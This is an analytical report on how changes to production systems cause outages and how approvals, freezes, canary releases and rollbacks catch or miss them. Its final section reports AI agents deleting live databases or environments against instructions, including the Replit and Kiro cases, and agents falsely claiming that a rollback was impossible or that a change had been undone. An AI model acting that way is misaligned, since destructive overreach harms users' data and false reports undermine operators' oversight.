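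Honeycomb's figures give a rough test of whether harmful overlaps between changes cause most incidents. AI tools helped its engineers merge about 2.5 times as many changes as before. If overlaps had dominated, incidents would have risen about sixfold. They rose to 2.9 times their starting level, from an average of 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026. Honeycomb describes this growth as roughly proportional to the volume of changes. But incidents rose from 32 to 53 between the first and second quarters of 2026, while the number of changes stayed about the same, so volume can't explain that whole rise. These were also mostly code changes that people had requested and reviewed. Agents that restart servers or shift traffic might interfere with each other more.

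Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI assistance, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Its older automated system has made more than 2.5 million maintenance changes, and Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the vast majority went through with no person involved. Singer mentions one automated upgrade in 2026 that passed every check but failed in production. One failure among so many changes is consistent with a very low risk per change, but Spotify hasn't published its total number of failures.

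In DORA's survey, teams that used more AI reported delivering changes faster but also having more failed changes and unplanned repairs, which is consistent with Honeycomb's evidence. This is a correlation in self-reported data, and it doesn't show how many of the failures depended on load or timing.

Large outages, meanwhile, have not become more common. In the Uptime Institute's surveys, the share of operators reporting an impactful outage in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. Downdetector's US and UK data also show a decline since about 2022, and its research director regards the cluster of outages in November 2026 as mostly coincidence. Companies may have reduced the risk per change or limited how far each failure spreads. But the Uptime figures mainly concern data-centre faults, and because they cover three-year periods, they are slow to reflect new trends.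 They are also too early to show what happens when agents take a large share of the actions.

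## Do approvals, freezes and maintenance windows prevent this harm?

Approvals, freezes and maintenance windows prevent some of this harm. A window or a freeze keeps changes out of the hours or weeks when a system is likely to be busy, and a shared calendar can show that two teams plan to work on the same machines. But all of these controls rely on forecasts of the system's state. There is also little evidence that approval boards reduce the rate of failed changes.

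### From request to maintenance window

In the classical process, an engineer files a change request, which describes the change, the planned time and how to undo it. The request then gets a risk class. The *Change Management Policy Procedure* (2017) from University of Central Florida IT uses three common classes. Standard changes carry very little risk and need only a record. Normal changes go through the full process. Emergency changes must happen as soon as possible, for instance to end a major incident.

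A change advisory board, with members from several teams, reviews the changes that need approval. The board described in Auburn University's *Quality Assurance* meets weekly, and the university's IT office reviewed 1,701 changes in 2020, or about 33 a week. If the board handled all of them in two-hour meetings, each change would get less than four minutes.

Many organisations also set maintenance windows, which are agreed periods for disruptive work, often at night. Some freeze most changes during busy seasons.

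| Control | What it can take into account | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Change request | The change itself and what its author knows | Anything that happens after the author writes it |
| Risk class | How similar changes usually go | How today's system differs from the usual one |
| Approval board | Other teams' plans and business dates such as paydays | Live load, failed machines and latent defects |
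| Maintenance window | The load expected at that hour | Unusual load, and limits that don't depend on load |
| Freeze | The load expected that season | Restarts and traffic shifts, if it covers only code |
| Calendar | Planned work that people have entered | Automated actions, suppliers' changes and urgent repairs |

Suppose a board meets on Tuesday and approves a restart for Thursday. If something that matters to the restart changes once a day on average, the formula for outdated checks gives an 86% chance that it will change at least once in those two days. If it changes once a week on average, the chance is 25%. *IT Change Management*, from the US physics laboratory SLAC, gives one week as the preferred notice, and that longer wait would raise the 25% to 63%.

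The board could approve the restart on two conditions: no other server is out of service, and load is below 60%. That would be much safer, but only if someone checks both conditions on Thursday.

### The FCA's review of a million changes

The most detailed figures on approval boards come from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. Its February 2021 review, *Implementing Technology Change*, covered more than a million production changes that a sample of firms made in 2019, and also drew on questionnaires and industry workshops. Sophie King reports in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* that each firm made 35,000 changes on average, which implies a sample of two to three dozen firms.

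Out-Law News' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives the failure rates. Of all changes, 1.6% caused an incident, for a total of 13,767 incidents, and 14% of those affected customers. Major changes failed at a rate of 3.8% and emergency changes at 1.5%. (At 1.6%, 13,767 incidents correspond to only about 860,000 changes, so the rate may not cover the whole sample.)

Changes were the root cause of 7.4% of customer-facing incidents but 24% of high-severity ones, according to an FCA finding quoted in Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021).

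The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected no changes all year. The FCA said this raised questions about boards as a safeguard, and suggested they might work more like flight control, coordinating changes rather than judging them. Firms were confident in their approvals, but Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) points out that the FCA's other findings don't support that confidence.

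A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, though. If 3.8% of major changes are bad, a perfect board would approve the other 96.2%. To judge a board, we would need to know how many of the changes it rejected would have failed. Suppose a board rejects 10 of every 100 major changes, and 3.8% of those it approves still fail. It prevented about 0.4 failures if the rejected changes were as likely to fail as the approved ones, and 10 if all of them would have failed. The FCA's figures fit either case. A board that rejected nothing can have helped only in other ways, such as by moving a change to a better day.

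The low failure rate of emergency changes is also hard to interpret. It doesn't necessarily show that review adds little, even though these changes get less review than normal ones. The FCA speculated that staff take more care in an emergency, or that an incident is often already open. If one is open, staff might record any further damage under it.

Firms did better if their governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year, if they relied less on old technology, and if they released smaller changes more often. According to FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK's financial firms still rely on legacy tech*, the firms with the fewest change-related incidents spent 50% to 75% of their IT budget on change. These correlations come from a few dozen firms at most, and Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021) note in *Implementing Technology Change Successes and Pitfalls in Financial Services*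 that the factors are interlinked. For example, a firm with modern systems can release small changes more easily, so we can't tell whether the modern systems or the small releases prevent incidents.

Two other findings are more directly about context. The most consistent threat to a change was its dependence on other projects, which an approval board or a change calendar can help with. But most firms did not effectively track their suppliers' changes, so neither control could have shown those changes.

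### DORA's survey on external approval

DORA, the Google Cloud research group, surveyed almost 1,000 technology professionals for its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019). Respondents whose organisations required approval from an outside board or senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA also tested whether formal approval was associated with a lower change failure rate and found no evidence that it was. It found support for the idea that more approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which are riskier.

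The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because DORA's performance groups combine the failure rate with how often teams release, how quickly a change reaches production and how fast the service recovers. A team that waits for a weekly approval board will release more slowly and could rank lower even if its changes never fail.

The result on failure rates is more relevant, but respondents chose their rates from broad bands, the lowest of which ran from 0% to 15%. A team that cut its rate from 3.8% to 1.6% would have given the same answer before and after, so the survey could have missed an improvement larger than any difference the FCA reported between types of change.

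Failures could also have led firms to add approvals. The answers all come from one point in time, so they can't show which came first, and DORA says that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong. If so, firms with approval boards may have had more failures to begin with, which could hide a benefit of the boards. DORA also recruited through mailing lists, social media and respondents' own contacts. It acknowledges that its sample probably consists of organisations already familiar with DevOps, an approach that combines development and operations and favours frequent automated releases.

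A 2018 book by DORA researchers, quoted in Johnston's *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (2021), calls external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". The book reports that external approval correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the change failure rate. It therefore doesn't show that external approval makes a change more likely to fail.

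DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that colleagues review each change during development, with automated tests and monitoring to catch problems later. It says that approval boards are good at announcing changes, but their members may be too far from the work to understand the consequences. A colleague will usually understand the code better. However, code review often happens before the change is scheduled, so the reviewer knows no more than the board about the system's state when the change goes live.

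### When staff skipped the board

Finansinspektionen's *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), a decision by the Swedish financial regulator, describes how Swedbank staff changed a critical system in April 2022 outside its maintenance window and without going to the board. Incorrect parameters stopped about 1.7 million deposits and left almost 960,000 customers with wrong balances. The regulator fined the bank 850 million kronor for poor internal control rather than for the error itself.

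Under Swedbank's rules, the board had to consider whether the timing was suitable, including when salaries were due. But the incorrect parameters would probably have done harm on any day, and a board might not have noticed them. The staff also skipped the risk assessment and the recovery plan. Swedbank thought that ignoring the process had probably slowed its analysis and made the impact larger. So the assessment and plan might have limited the damage even if the board had approved the mistake.

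### Freezes and quiet hours

In *Fail at Scale* (2015), Maurer reports that Facebook had far fewer incidents at weekends, although traffic was about the same all week. In one six-month period, only two weeks had no incidents: Christmas week and the week when employees were writing peer reviews. Most of the incidents were too minor for users to notice. The most likely explanation for the quiet periods is that engineers were making fewer changes. This suggests that a freeze would reduce incidents while it lasts, but doesn't show that it would reduce the total over a year.

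*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on freezes is scarce. The paper studies an alternative at Meta that holds back only the riskiest code changes. The table shows how several versions of this approach would have performed on past data. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), also from Meta, tested other thresholds.

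| Which changes are held back | Share of changes held back | Share of outage-causing changes among them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those touching files that experts chose | 27.3% | 38% | Mockus and colleagues |
| Riskiest, by a model of each file | 27.3% | 56% | Mockus and colleagues |
| Riskiest, by a model of each change | 27.3% | 60.8% | Mockus and colleagues |
| Riskiest 5%, by a model of each change | 5% | 18.7% | *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* |
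| Riskiest 10% | 10% | 27.9% | *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* |
| Riskiest 50% | 50% | 84.6% | *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* |

In the 2023 holiday season, Meta held back 16% of changes, then let about a third of those through after engineers explained why they were needed. Engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous year's season, yet outages fell by 52%, or about 66% per change. This compares only two seasons at one company, and other improvements at Meta could account for part of the drop.

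Amazon's Prime Video is also interested in narrower freezes. It blocks all changes during big live sports events, although only about 5% of its changes lead to incidents. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) built a model that found 79% of the risky changes in a test set, and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky.

These models estimate harm mostly from the change (*a* in the earlier notation) and use little information about the system's state (*s*). Kurup and colleagues' model uses only features of the code change. Meta's also uses the history of outages in the affected code, which may partly reflect how sensitive that part of the system is. Neither model uses server load or ongoing maintenance. They should therefore be better at catching ordinary bugs than harm that depends on the system's state.

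A blanket freeze avoids this problem because it also stops changes that look safe. The usual objection is that the changes pile up. Suppose a team that makes 50 changes a day freezes them for ten working days, then releases the 500 waiting changes over the next five days along with its normal work. During those five days it makes 150 changes a day, three times the usual rate, and has nine times as many overlaps between changes each day. Over the whole fifteen days, it has three times as many overlaps as it would have without a freeze. If it had held back only 16% of changes, the increase would be about 5%.

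The freeze may still be worthwhile. If a failure in the busy season does five times as much harm as one afterwards, a freeze reduces the expected harm from the postponed changes unless they become at least five times as likely to fail. Nobody seems to have measured how much failures increase after a freeze. Mockus and colleagues compared only the holiday seasons, so their figures would not include any failures that Meta postponed until later in January.

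Maintenance windows also crowd changes together. The average firm in the FCA's data made about 96 changes a day. If it spread them evenly over 24 hours, a five-minute-old check would have a 28% chance of being out of date. If it made them all in a four-hour window each night, the chance would be 86%. If only one change in ten mattered to the check, the chances would be 3% and 18%. Quiet hours give operators more headroom but make their changes more likely to collide. The calendar can offset this if people enter their work accurately.

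Low traffic also doesn't help if the limit doesn't depend on traffic. In 2020, engineers pushed Kinesis over its thread limit in the middle of the night.

### The dispute over hurried security patches

After the outages of November 2026, some people blamed companies for changing their systems too fast. AI models had recently found thousands of security flaws. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix the flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

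A spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner linked badly implemented patches to the bank outages and the National Security Agency (NSA) outage. The *Washington Sun* reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the outages to "a deluge of patches". Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also pointed to patching on a much larger scale than before.

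The public evidence is narrower, since the NSA's incident is the only one that Hochstein could tie to patching. The agency's classified internal network slowed down on 17 November. The trigger was reportedly a patch for flaws revealed the month before in PHP, a programming language for websites. Too little is public to tell whether the same patch would have been harmless on another day. JPMorgan Chase mentioned a software bug and Apple mentioned an internal update. Either could have involved a security patch, but neither company said so in its published statement.

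The two largest outages don't fit the explanation well. Microsoft's defective update had been running since July, and the FAA's outage began with a router. Bank executives and the NSA know their own systems far better than outsiders do, but their account reached the public second-hand. It also suits them, because it makes the outages look like a side effect of necessary security work.

Downdetector's figures fit the view of its research director, Mark Giles, that the timing was mostly coincidence. Gioino reports four large US outages that week. If large outages happened independently at an average of 1.2 a week, about 3% of weeks would have four or more, which is one or two weeks a year. Two other weeks in the past year had more than four, so the cluster is not very surprising. But these figures don't show what caused each outage, and hurried patches could have caused several that happened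 to fall in the same week.

Waiting to patch is dangerous too, because attackers can use a flaw until someone fixes it. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

We can set the two risks against each other. Suppose that testing a patch for *d* days lowers the chance that it causes an outage from *p₁* to *p₂*. An outage costs *C*, a successful attack costs *B*, and the chance of an attack is *q* a day. Testing is worth the delay if

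*(p₁ − p₂)C > qdB*.

Suppose testing a patch lowers the chance of an outage from 4% to 1%, and an attack costs 20 times as much as an outage. If the chance of an attack is 0.05% a day, testing is worthwhile if it takes less than three days. If AI tools make attacks ten times as likely, the limit falls to about seven hours. These numbers are invented, but they show how Arora and Steinhauer can both be right, since untested patches may cause more outages and it may still be sensible to install them.

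A short delay may be enough to prevent context-dependent harm. In the first case, holding a patch for twelve hours, until traffic is low, adds an expected attack cost of 0.5% of *C*. That is less than the operator saves if waiting removes even a quarter of the 4% outage risk. In the second case, the same delay adds an expected attack cost of 5% of *C*, more than the patch's entire expected outage cost.

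Having many patches to install at once also weakens the approval process. SLAC automatically treats most requests planned within three business days as emergencies, and the *IT Change Management Standard* of UNT System, a Texas university system, lists critical security patches as a reason for an emergency change. SLAC's monthly Windows patches skip the board because it has approved them in advance as routine. Emergency changes did well in the FCA's data, but if that was because staff gave each one extra attention, the result won't hold when there are hundreds of them.

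## What do canary releases catch, and what do they miss?

A canary release tries a change on the live system, so it depends less on predicting the system's state than an approval or a freeze does. It is good at catching faults that appear within minutes on the machines that received the change. It is much worse at catching harm that comes later, occurs only under unusual conditions, or affects something all the machines share.

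### From one percent to everyone

*Making "Push on Green" a Reality* (Klein, Betser and Monroe, 2014) describes canaries at Google that typically received 1% or 0.1% of production traffic. Engineers updated the canary machines in one data centre and ran tests. For some services, they also let the new version "soak", or run for a while, because some faults appear only after enough errors have accumulated. If the canary stayed healthy, they updated the rest of that data centre and then repeated the process in the next one. They could shut off a canary that had problems and leave the old version running everywhere else.

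Meta has automated most of these decisions. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks every change to code or settings on its way into production. At each phase, it looks at measures such as errors, crashes and processor use on the updated machines, and often compares these with the same measures in a control group without the change. If a measure crosses its limit, most of Meta's pipelines roll the change back, while some pause and call an engineer.

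The control group matters because load changes throughout the day. If engineers update a server at 8 a.m. and it is slower at 9, the new version may be the cause, or more people may have started work. The control group's load changes in the same way, so a difference between the groups is more likely to come from the update.

### How many requests a canary needs

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a second, of which 0.1% normally fail. A 1% canary handles 100 requests a second, or 60,000 in ten minutes, and about 60 of those would fail at the normal rate. If the new version doubles the error rate to 0.2%, about 120 will fail.

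The standard error measures how much a count typically differs from its average by chance. For *n* requests that each fail with probability *p*, it is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which is 7.7 here. The 60 extra errors equal more than seven standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

| Requests a second, whole service | Canary share | Canary requests in ten minutes | Expected errors at 0.1% | Expected errors at 0.2% | Increase, in standard errors |
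|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 60,000 | 60 | 120 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 6,000 | 6 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 600 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The small service in the last row would have to run its canary for almost 17 hours to collect 60,000 requests. Meta lets engineers skip some checks on the smallest canaries because the results would mean too little.

These figures assume the normal error rate is known, which is reasonable if the other 99% of machines are the control group. If the control group is as small as the canary, chance affects both counts, and the 7.7 falls to about 4.5. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but one faulty machine can produce hundreds of errors, and a 1% canary may be only a few machines. A real canary therefore needs a wider margin.

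False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a program makes 250 comparisons during a rollout, such as 50 measures in each of five phases, and stops the rollout if any result is more than three standard errors too high. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would stop about 29% of harmless rollouts. KL and colleagues report that engineers stop investigating checks that are often wrong. A false alarm also leaves more of Meta's machines partly updated, which increases the number of states the system can be in.

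Meta cut its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, partly by letting engineers replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data. KL and colleagues don't report the share of harmful changes that the program catches. That figure would help show whether the checks now miss more of them, since the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to loosen the limits.

### A shared database at 70%

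Now suppose that this service is the only user of a database that is 70% busy. A new version sends 40% more queries for each request. Its answers are correct and its own servers are healthy.

If a fraction *f* of the traffic goes to the new version, the database's load is 70% × (1 + 0.4*f*). The last column of the table uses the simple queue model from the ten-server example, in which response time is inversely proportional to spare capacity.

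| Traffic on the new version | Database load | Database response time, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.3% | 1.01 times |
| 10% | 72.8% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 84% | 1.9 times |
| 100% | 98% | 15 times |

The 1% canary makes the database about 1% slower, which is easy to mistake for noise. Comparing it with the control group doesn't help, because requests from both groups wait for the same database. Even at 50%, when the database takes almost twice as long to answer, the comparison shows little difference.

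A canary can still expose this fault if someone measures queries per request, which would be 40% higher on the canary. But Meta's default checks cover general signs of health such as processor use, memory, crashes and errors, and KL and colleagues found that most teams never changed the defaults. Multiplying the 70% load by 1.4 gives 98% after a full rollout, but this assumes that load grows in proportion to the rollout. In OpenAI's telemetry rollout, the work per request also grew with the size of the cluster.

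Meta now also runs the checks that belong to a service's most important dependencies, including ones that other teams own. In the example, a database check with a limit of 80% would pass at 1% and 10% of the rollout, but would stop it at 50%. That should be early enough, provided the rollout pauses at 50% during a busy hour. At night, the database might be only 40% busy, and the full rollout would raise its load to 56%. Every phase would pass, but the load would reach 98% the next day.

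Microsoft Azure had a similar outage in Sweden on 29 September 2026. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a planned deployment cleared an internal service's caches at peak hours. Two defects in how the service read its caches made the effect worse, and traffic to a shared backend rose to about 20 times normal. The backend's health check required a database connection, which overloaded instances couldn't make. Automation restarted those instances, which sent even more traffic to the rest.

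Customers of Azure's AI services had errors and delays for almost six hours. The deployment had started 25 minutes before the first failures, but engineers did not trace the traffic to it until half an hour after service had recovered. It had changed a different service from the one where the failures occurred.

Tests can put load on shared services even before a canary starts. *FIRE* (2026) studies experiments that replay calls through a change still under review. These calls can reach the same dependencies as production traffic. In one measured rollout, running experiments only for code that a change could affect cut the number of experiments by 25%.

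### Late effects, rare states and instant changes

A canary can't detect a fault that appears after the canary ends. If a rollout has five 30-minute phases, a fault that takes three hours to appear will reach every machine before it does visible harm. Longer phases help with delays of hours or days, but the Microsoft 365 defect of November 2026 showed no symptoms for more than three months.

A canary can also miss faults that occur only under rare conditions, because it may handle too few affected requests to reveal them. Hilton gives the example of a version that fails only for users with an apostrophe in their name. Suppose a fault affects one request in 100,000. A canary that handles 60,000 requests has a 45% chance of encountering the fault at least once, and one error more than the usual 60 would be indistinguishable from normal variation. After a full rollout at 10,000 requests a second,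 the same fault would cause 8,640 failures a day.

Some changes also reach every machine almost at once. Klein and colleagues distinguish settings that take effect after a restart, which engineers can apply to one group of programs at a time, from settings that running programs pick up automatically. The automatic settings are convenient for large changes but tend to spread more widely. KL and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, as a case of inadequate checking during deployment.

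Operators often have a good reason to move fast. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft network that delivers websites and other online services, takes two to three weeks to release its own software. But customers expect changes to their settings to take effect worldwide within 5 to 10 minutes, according to Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*. That leaves hardly any time to watch a canary release for problems. Meta's *Trust but canary configuration safety at scale* (2026) argues that safeguards such as staged rollouts matter more as AI speeds up development.

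### Results at Microsoft, Google and Meta

The most detailed results come from Gandalf, a program that Microsoft built to monitor releases across Azure. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 300 deployments a day, with about 45% of Azure's clusters receiving several in one day. When machines began to fail, engineers often had to work out which change had caused the failures.

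Gandalf forecasts the normal number of each kind of fault from the past 30 days and flags large departures from it. Each fault counts as evidence against the components recently updated on that machine, with more weight given to the latest updates. Faults that were already happening before an update count as evidence that the update was not the cause. Gandalf also checks whether the faults are concentrated on updated machines. It makes a quick decision in about five minutes and a more thorough one, using up to 30 days of data, in about three hours.

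Between January and November 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software on the machines that host customers' programs. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 92.4%. Of the releases it stopped, 99.2% were still in the test, canary or pilot stages. Li and colleagues put its recall, the share of real faults it caught, at 100%, but they mean only that no bad release caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf may therefore have missed smaller faults.

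For the services that manage the cloud, the paper reports that Gandalf had a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 99.8% over more than 1,200 regional deployments. The recall figure looks too high. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, 2 of them false, and missed 2 real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real faults, a recall of 94.9%, which is still very good. The 99.8% matches the share of all deployments in which it missed nothing.

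Some of these catches involved harm that depended on context. A new version of a disk service passed the early stages, then failed in the South France region, where it exposed a bug in another component. Gandalf stopped the rollout after it had affected three customer subscriptions. Another catch was a network update that made machines crash one to three days later because the upgrade script did not cover one version of the hardware.

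Gandalf could also attribute a failure to the wrong change. One faulty update deleted an important folder without causing immediate trouble. When a customer later updated an operating system that used the folder, the machine failed, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update. That update did trigger the failure, but stopping it would have left the folder missing for the next program that needed it.

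Google built a shared Canary Analysis Service, which KL and colleagues consider the closest comparison to Meta's program. Google and Netflix also released Kayenta, an open-source tool for the same purpose, according to *Google Taps Netflix for Open Source Canary Analysis*.

Meta has concentrated on very small slowdowns. *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang et al., 2024) describes tests that look for slowdowns as small as 0.01% before release. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang et al., 2024) describes a tool that Meta had used for seven years to find small slowdowns in production. According to sysdesign-wiki's *FBDetect*, by April 2026 the tool could detect a slowdown of 0.005% and was finding thousands of slowdowns a week, and an AI agent had begun to handle some of the fixes.

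A 0.005% slowdown across a million machines wastes the equivalent of 50 machines, so this work mainly saves money. It also suggests that operators could easily measure the 40% load increase in the database example, which is 8,000 times as large. It is harder to know which quantity to measure and how it will affect a shared system at full scale.

### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Azure Front Door failed worldwide from 15:41 UTC on 29 October until 00:05 the next day, according to *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption*, a notice from Cambrionix, a customer. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) lists Microsoft 365 and Xbox Live among the affected services.

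When a customer changes a setting, Front Door's control plane translates it into an internal format and sends it to servers at more than 200 sites. Tiwari and colleagues explain that a particular sequence of valid customer changes, spread across two versions of the control plane, produced data incompatible with the servers' software.

The servers loaded the data and reported success, then crashed during a later clean-up step.

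| Step | On each server | Signal to the rollout system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main process loads the new settings | No fault |
| 2 | Worker processes use them for new requests | Errors and delays within limits |
| 3 | The server finishes applying the settings | Success, so the rollout can continue |
| 4 | The main process frees memory that it no longer needs, and a latent bug makes it crash | None until the crash |

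Front Door released settings in stages and checked the servers' health at each stage. Every check passed, so the settings spread worldwide. The completed rollout also put the harmful settings into the "last known good" copy that Front Door keeps for automatic rollback.

ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis October 29 2025* (2025) found that servers were refusing connections immediately, whereas an overloaded service usually slows down first. The immediate refusals pointed to a fault in the servers themselves, which extra capacity would not have fixed.

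Engineers blocked further changes at 17:30 and began restoring a "last known good" configuration at 17:40, presumably from an older copy. But the servers took about 4.5 hours to recover. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Azure Front Door* that another defect had made the servers discard their stored settings, so they had to translate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again before serving traffic. With the stored settings intact, recovery would have taken about an hour.

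In its early account, which InfoQ quotes, Microsoft blamed a software defect that let the change bypass safety checks. In the December account, the change passed the checks. The later account probably deserves more weight, and it is also more worrying, because stricter enforcement of the same checks would not have helped. Enforcement was the problem in a smaller Front Door outage on 9 October, when the checks blocked some harmful data but engineers bypassed them during a manual clean-up.

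Since then, Microsoft has made servers finish all their processing before they report success, so that a crash shows up within 10 seconds at every stage. It also added stages and longer waits. A settings change then took about 45 minutes to reach every site, which is a problem for a customer trying to block an attack. By March 2026, it took about 20 minutes.

Each server now also has a separate process, called the Food Taster, that loads new settings before the processes that serve customers do. In a drill in January 2026, engineers sent it faulty settings. It crashed as intended, and the system stopped the update within about five seconds. But the Food Taster handles no customer traffic, so it can't reveal a fault that appears only when real requests use the new settings.

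Another Azure service also counted updates as successful too early on 30 September 2026. A temporary restriction had paused operating system updates for network gateways. When it expired, a large number resumed within a short period and overloaded a shared control plane, a real example of the backlog that can follow a freeze. The updates were supposed to restart one gateway in each pair, wait until it was healthy and then restart the other. But restarted gateways counted as healthy before they had recovered their routing information, so in some pairs neither gateway could route traffic.

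### Canva, 12 November 2024

During one Canva release, the canary system missed a stalled download of a file that displays a panel in the editor, because it did not count unfinished requests as errors. Humphreys reports in *Canva incident report* that up to about 66% of data packets were being lost on the faulty route between Singapore and the United States. Cloudflare had combined the requests for the file into a single download, so everyone who needed it waited together.

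The canary system's main measure was the rate of JavaScript errors. If 1,000 people open a page, and it loads without errors for 700 while the other 300 are still waiting, the error rate is zero.

When the file arrived at 9:07, the waiting browsers all contacted Canva's API gateway, the entry point for requests to its services. The gateway had less capacity than usual because an earlier change to its monitoring code made parts of the program wait for a lock. Engineers had found this fault and had a fix due for release, but they had underestimated how serious it was. Within two minutes, the gateway's machines ran out of memory and the operating system shut down every copy of the program. Automation started replacements, which failed under the same load.

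Engineers tried adding more copies by hand, but this didn't work. At 9:29 they blocked all traffic to the site so that new copies could start without having to handle requests. They then let users back gradually, beginning with Australia. Surfing Complexity reports that full traffic had returned by 10:04.

Canva has since planned to count completed page loads as well as errors, and to limit how long browsers wait for a file. A count of completed loads would probably have exposed the problem well before 9:07. It would have wrongly suggested that the new version was faulty, but halting the release would still have been right because the download was failing for users. A smaller release would also have limited the surge when the file arrived.

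### When a rollback is risky

Hilton writes that Google's teams roll back first and investigate afterwards, because a repair written in a hurry often fails or makes things worse. This is a sensible default, but a rollback is itself an action on a production system, often taken when the system is already in trouble.

Stored data is the best-known difficulty. Klein and colleagues describe a case at Google in which engineers added a column to a database and assumed this was harmless. When they later rolled back the software, they had to roll back the database too, and lost the data in the new column, which Google needed for legal compliance. Hilton recommends splitting such a change into three steps:

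1. Release a version that can handle both the old and the new database layout but has no new features.
2. Change the database layout.
3. Release the version with the new features.

Engineers can then undo the last release without touching the database. Other services complicate this, because a version that relies on another service's new feature will break if the other team rolls that feature back. Hilton suggests waiting until the other service has had one more release, so that it can go back one version and still have the feature.

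Load can make a rollback dangerous too. If engineers roll back three of ten servers at a time, the other seven must carry the total load, so it can be at most 70% of capacity. Restarted servers may also begin with empty caches, which sends more work to the database. In a metastable failure, removing the faulty version may not end the overload.

Hilton advises teams that haven't rolled back for a few weeks to practice a rollback while the current version is working well. This can reveal broken tools and incompatible versions. But a successful practice run at a quiet hour is weak evidence that the system has enough spare capacity to roll back at peak load.

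Many outages are resolved without a rollback. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that rollbacks resolved 15.2% of incidents (8.9% by rolling back code and 6.3% by rolling back settings). Configuration fixes, including raising limits when a service had run short of capacity, resolved another 13.0%.

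## What has gone wrong when AI agents acted on production systems?

In most of the public cases, an AI agent deleted a live database or environment while working on something else, such as a web page or a test copy of a system. Some operators got all their data back within days, while others lost part of it.

Deleting a production database doesn't pass the counterfactual test just because deleting a test database is routine, since the two commands have different targets. But some commands don't name a target and act on whatever a settings file or open connection points to at the time, so the same command can clear a test system and later destroy live data. In other cases, the main problem is that the agent had more access than its task required or ignored an instruction.

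### Replit, July 2025: a deletion during a freeze

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days using the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then told it to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing. The agent deleted the production database anyway. *SNARE* (2026), citing the AI Incident Database, reports that the deletion removed the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

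The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked, while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. In both accounts the records were recoverable, and he might have given up on them if he had believed the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development had deleted data from production, which he called unacceptable and said should never be possible. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically and started work on a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

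The agent's reason for issuing the command is less clear. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and the explanation may not describe what led to the command. This agent had also just been wrong about the rollback.

The same command would have destroyed the same records a day earlier, regardless of the freeze, so the case fails the counterfactual test. The main failure was that the agent disobeyed the freeze. Separate development and production databases would still have protected the data, because a command issued in development could not have reached the live records.

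A smaller case from September 2025 also combined an ignored instruction with a false report. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who told an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live service without modifying what was already there. The agent changed a settings file, and the service failed to start. The agent then falsely claimed to have undone the change. It also added a software library without checking that the production environment could run it, which crashed the service and forced an emergency rollback. The library works in other environments, so the agent lacked a fact about the live system as well as disobeying its instructions.

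### Kiro, December 2025: delete and recreate

Kiro is an AI coding tool that Amazon sells and uses itself. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on an outage at AWS, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

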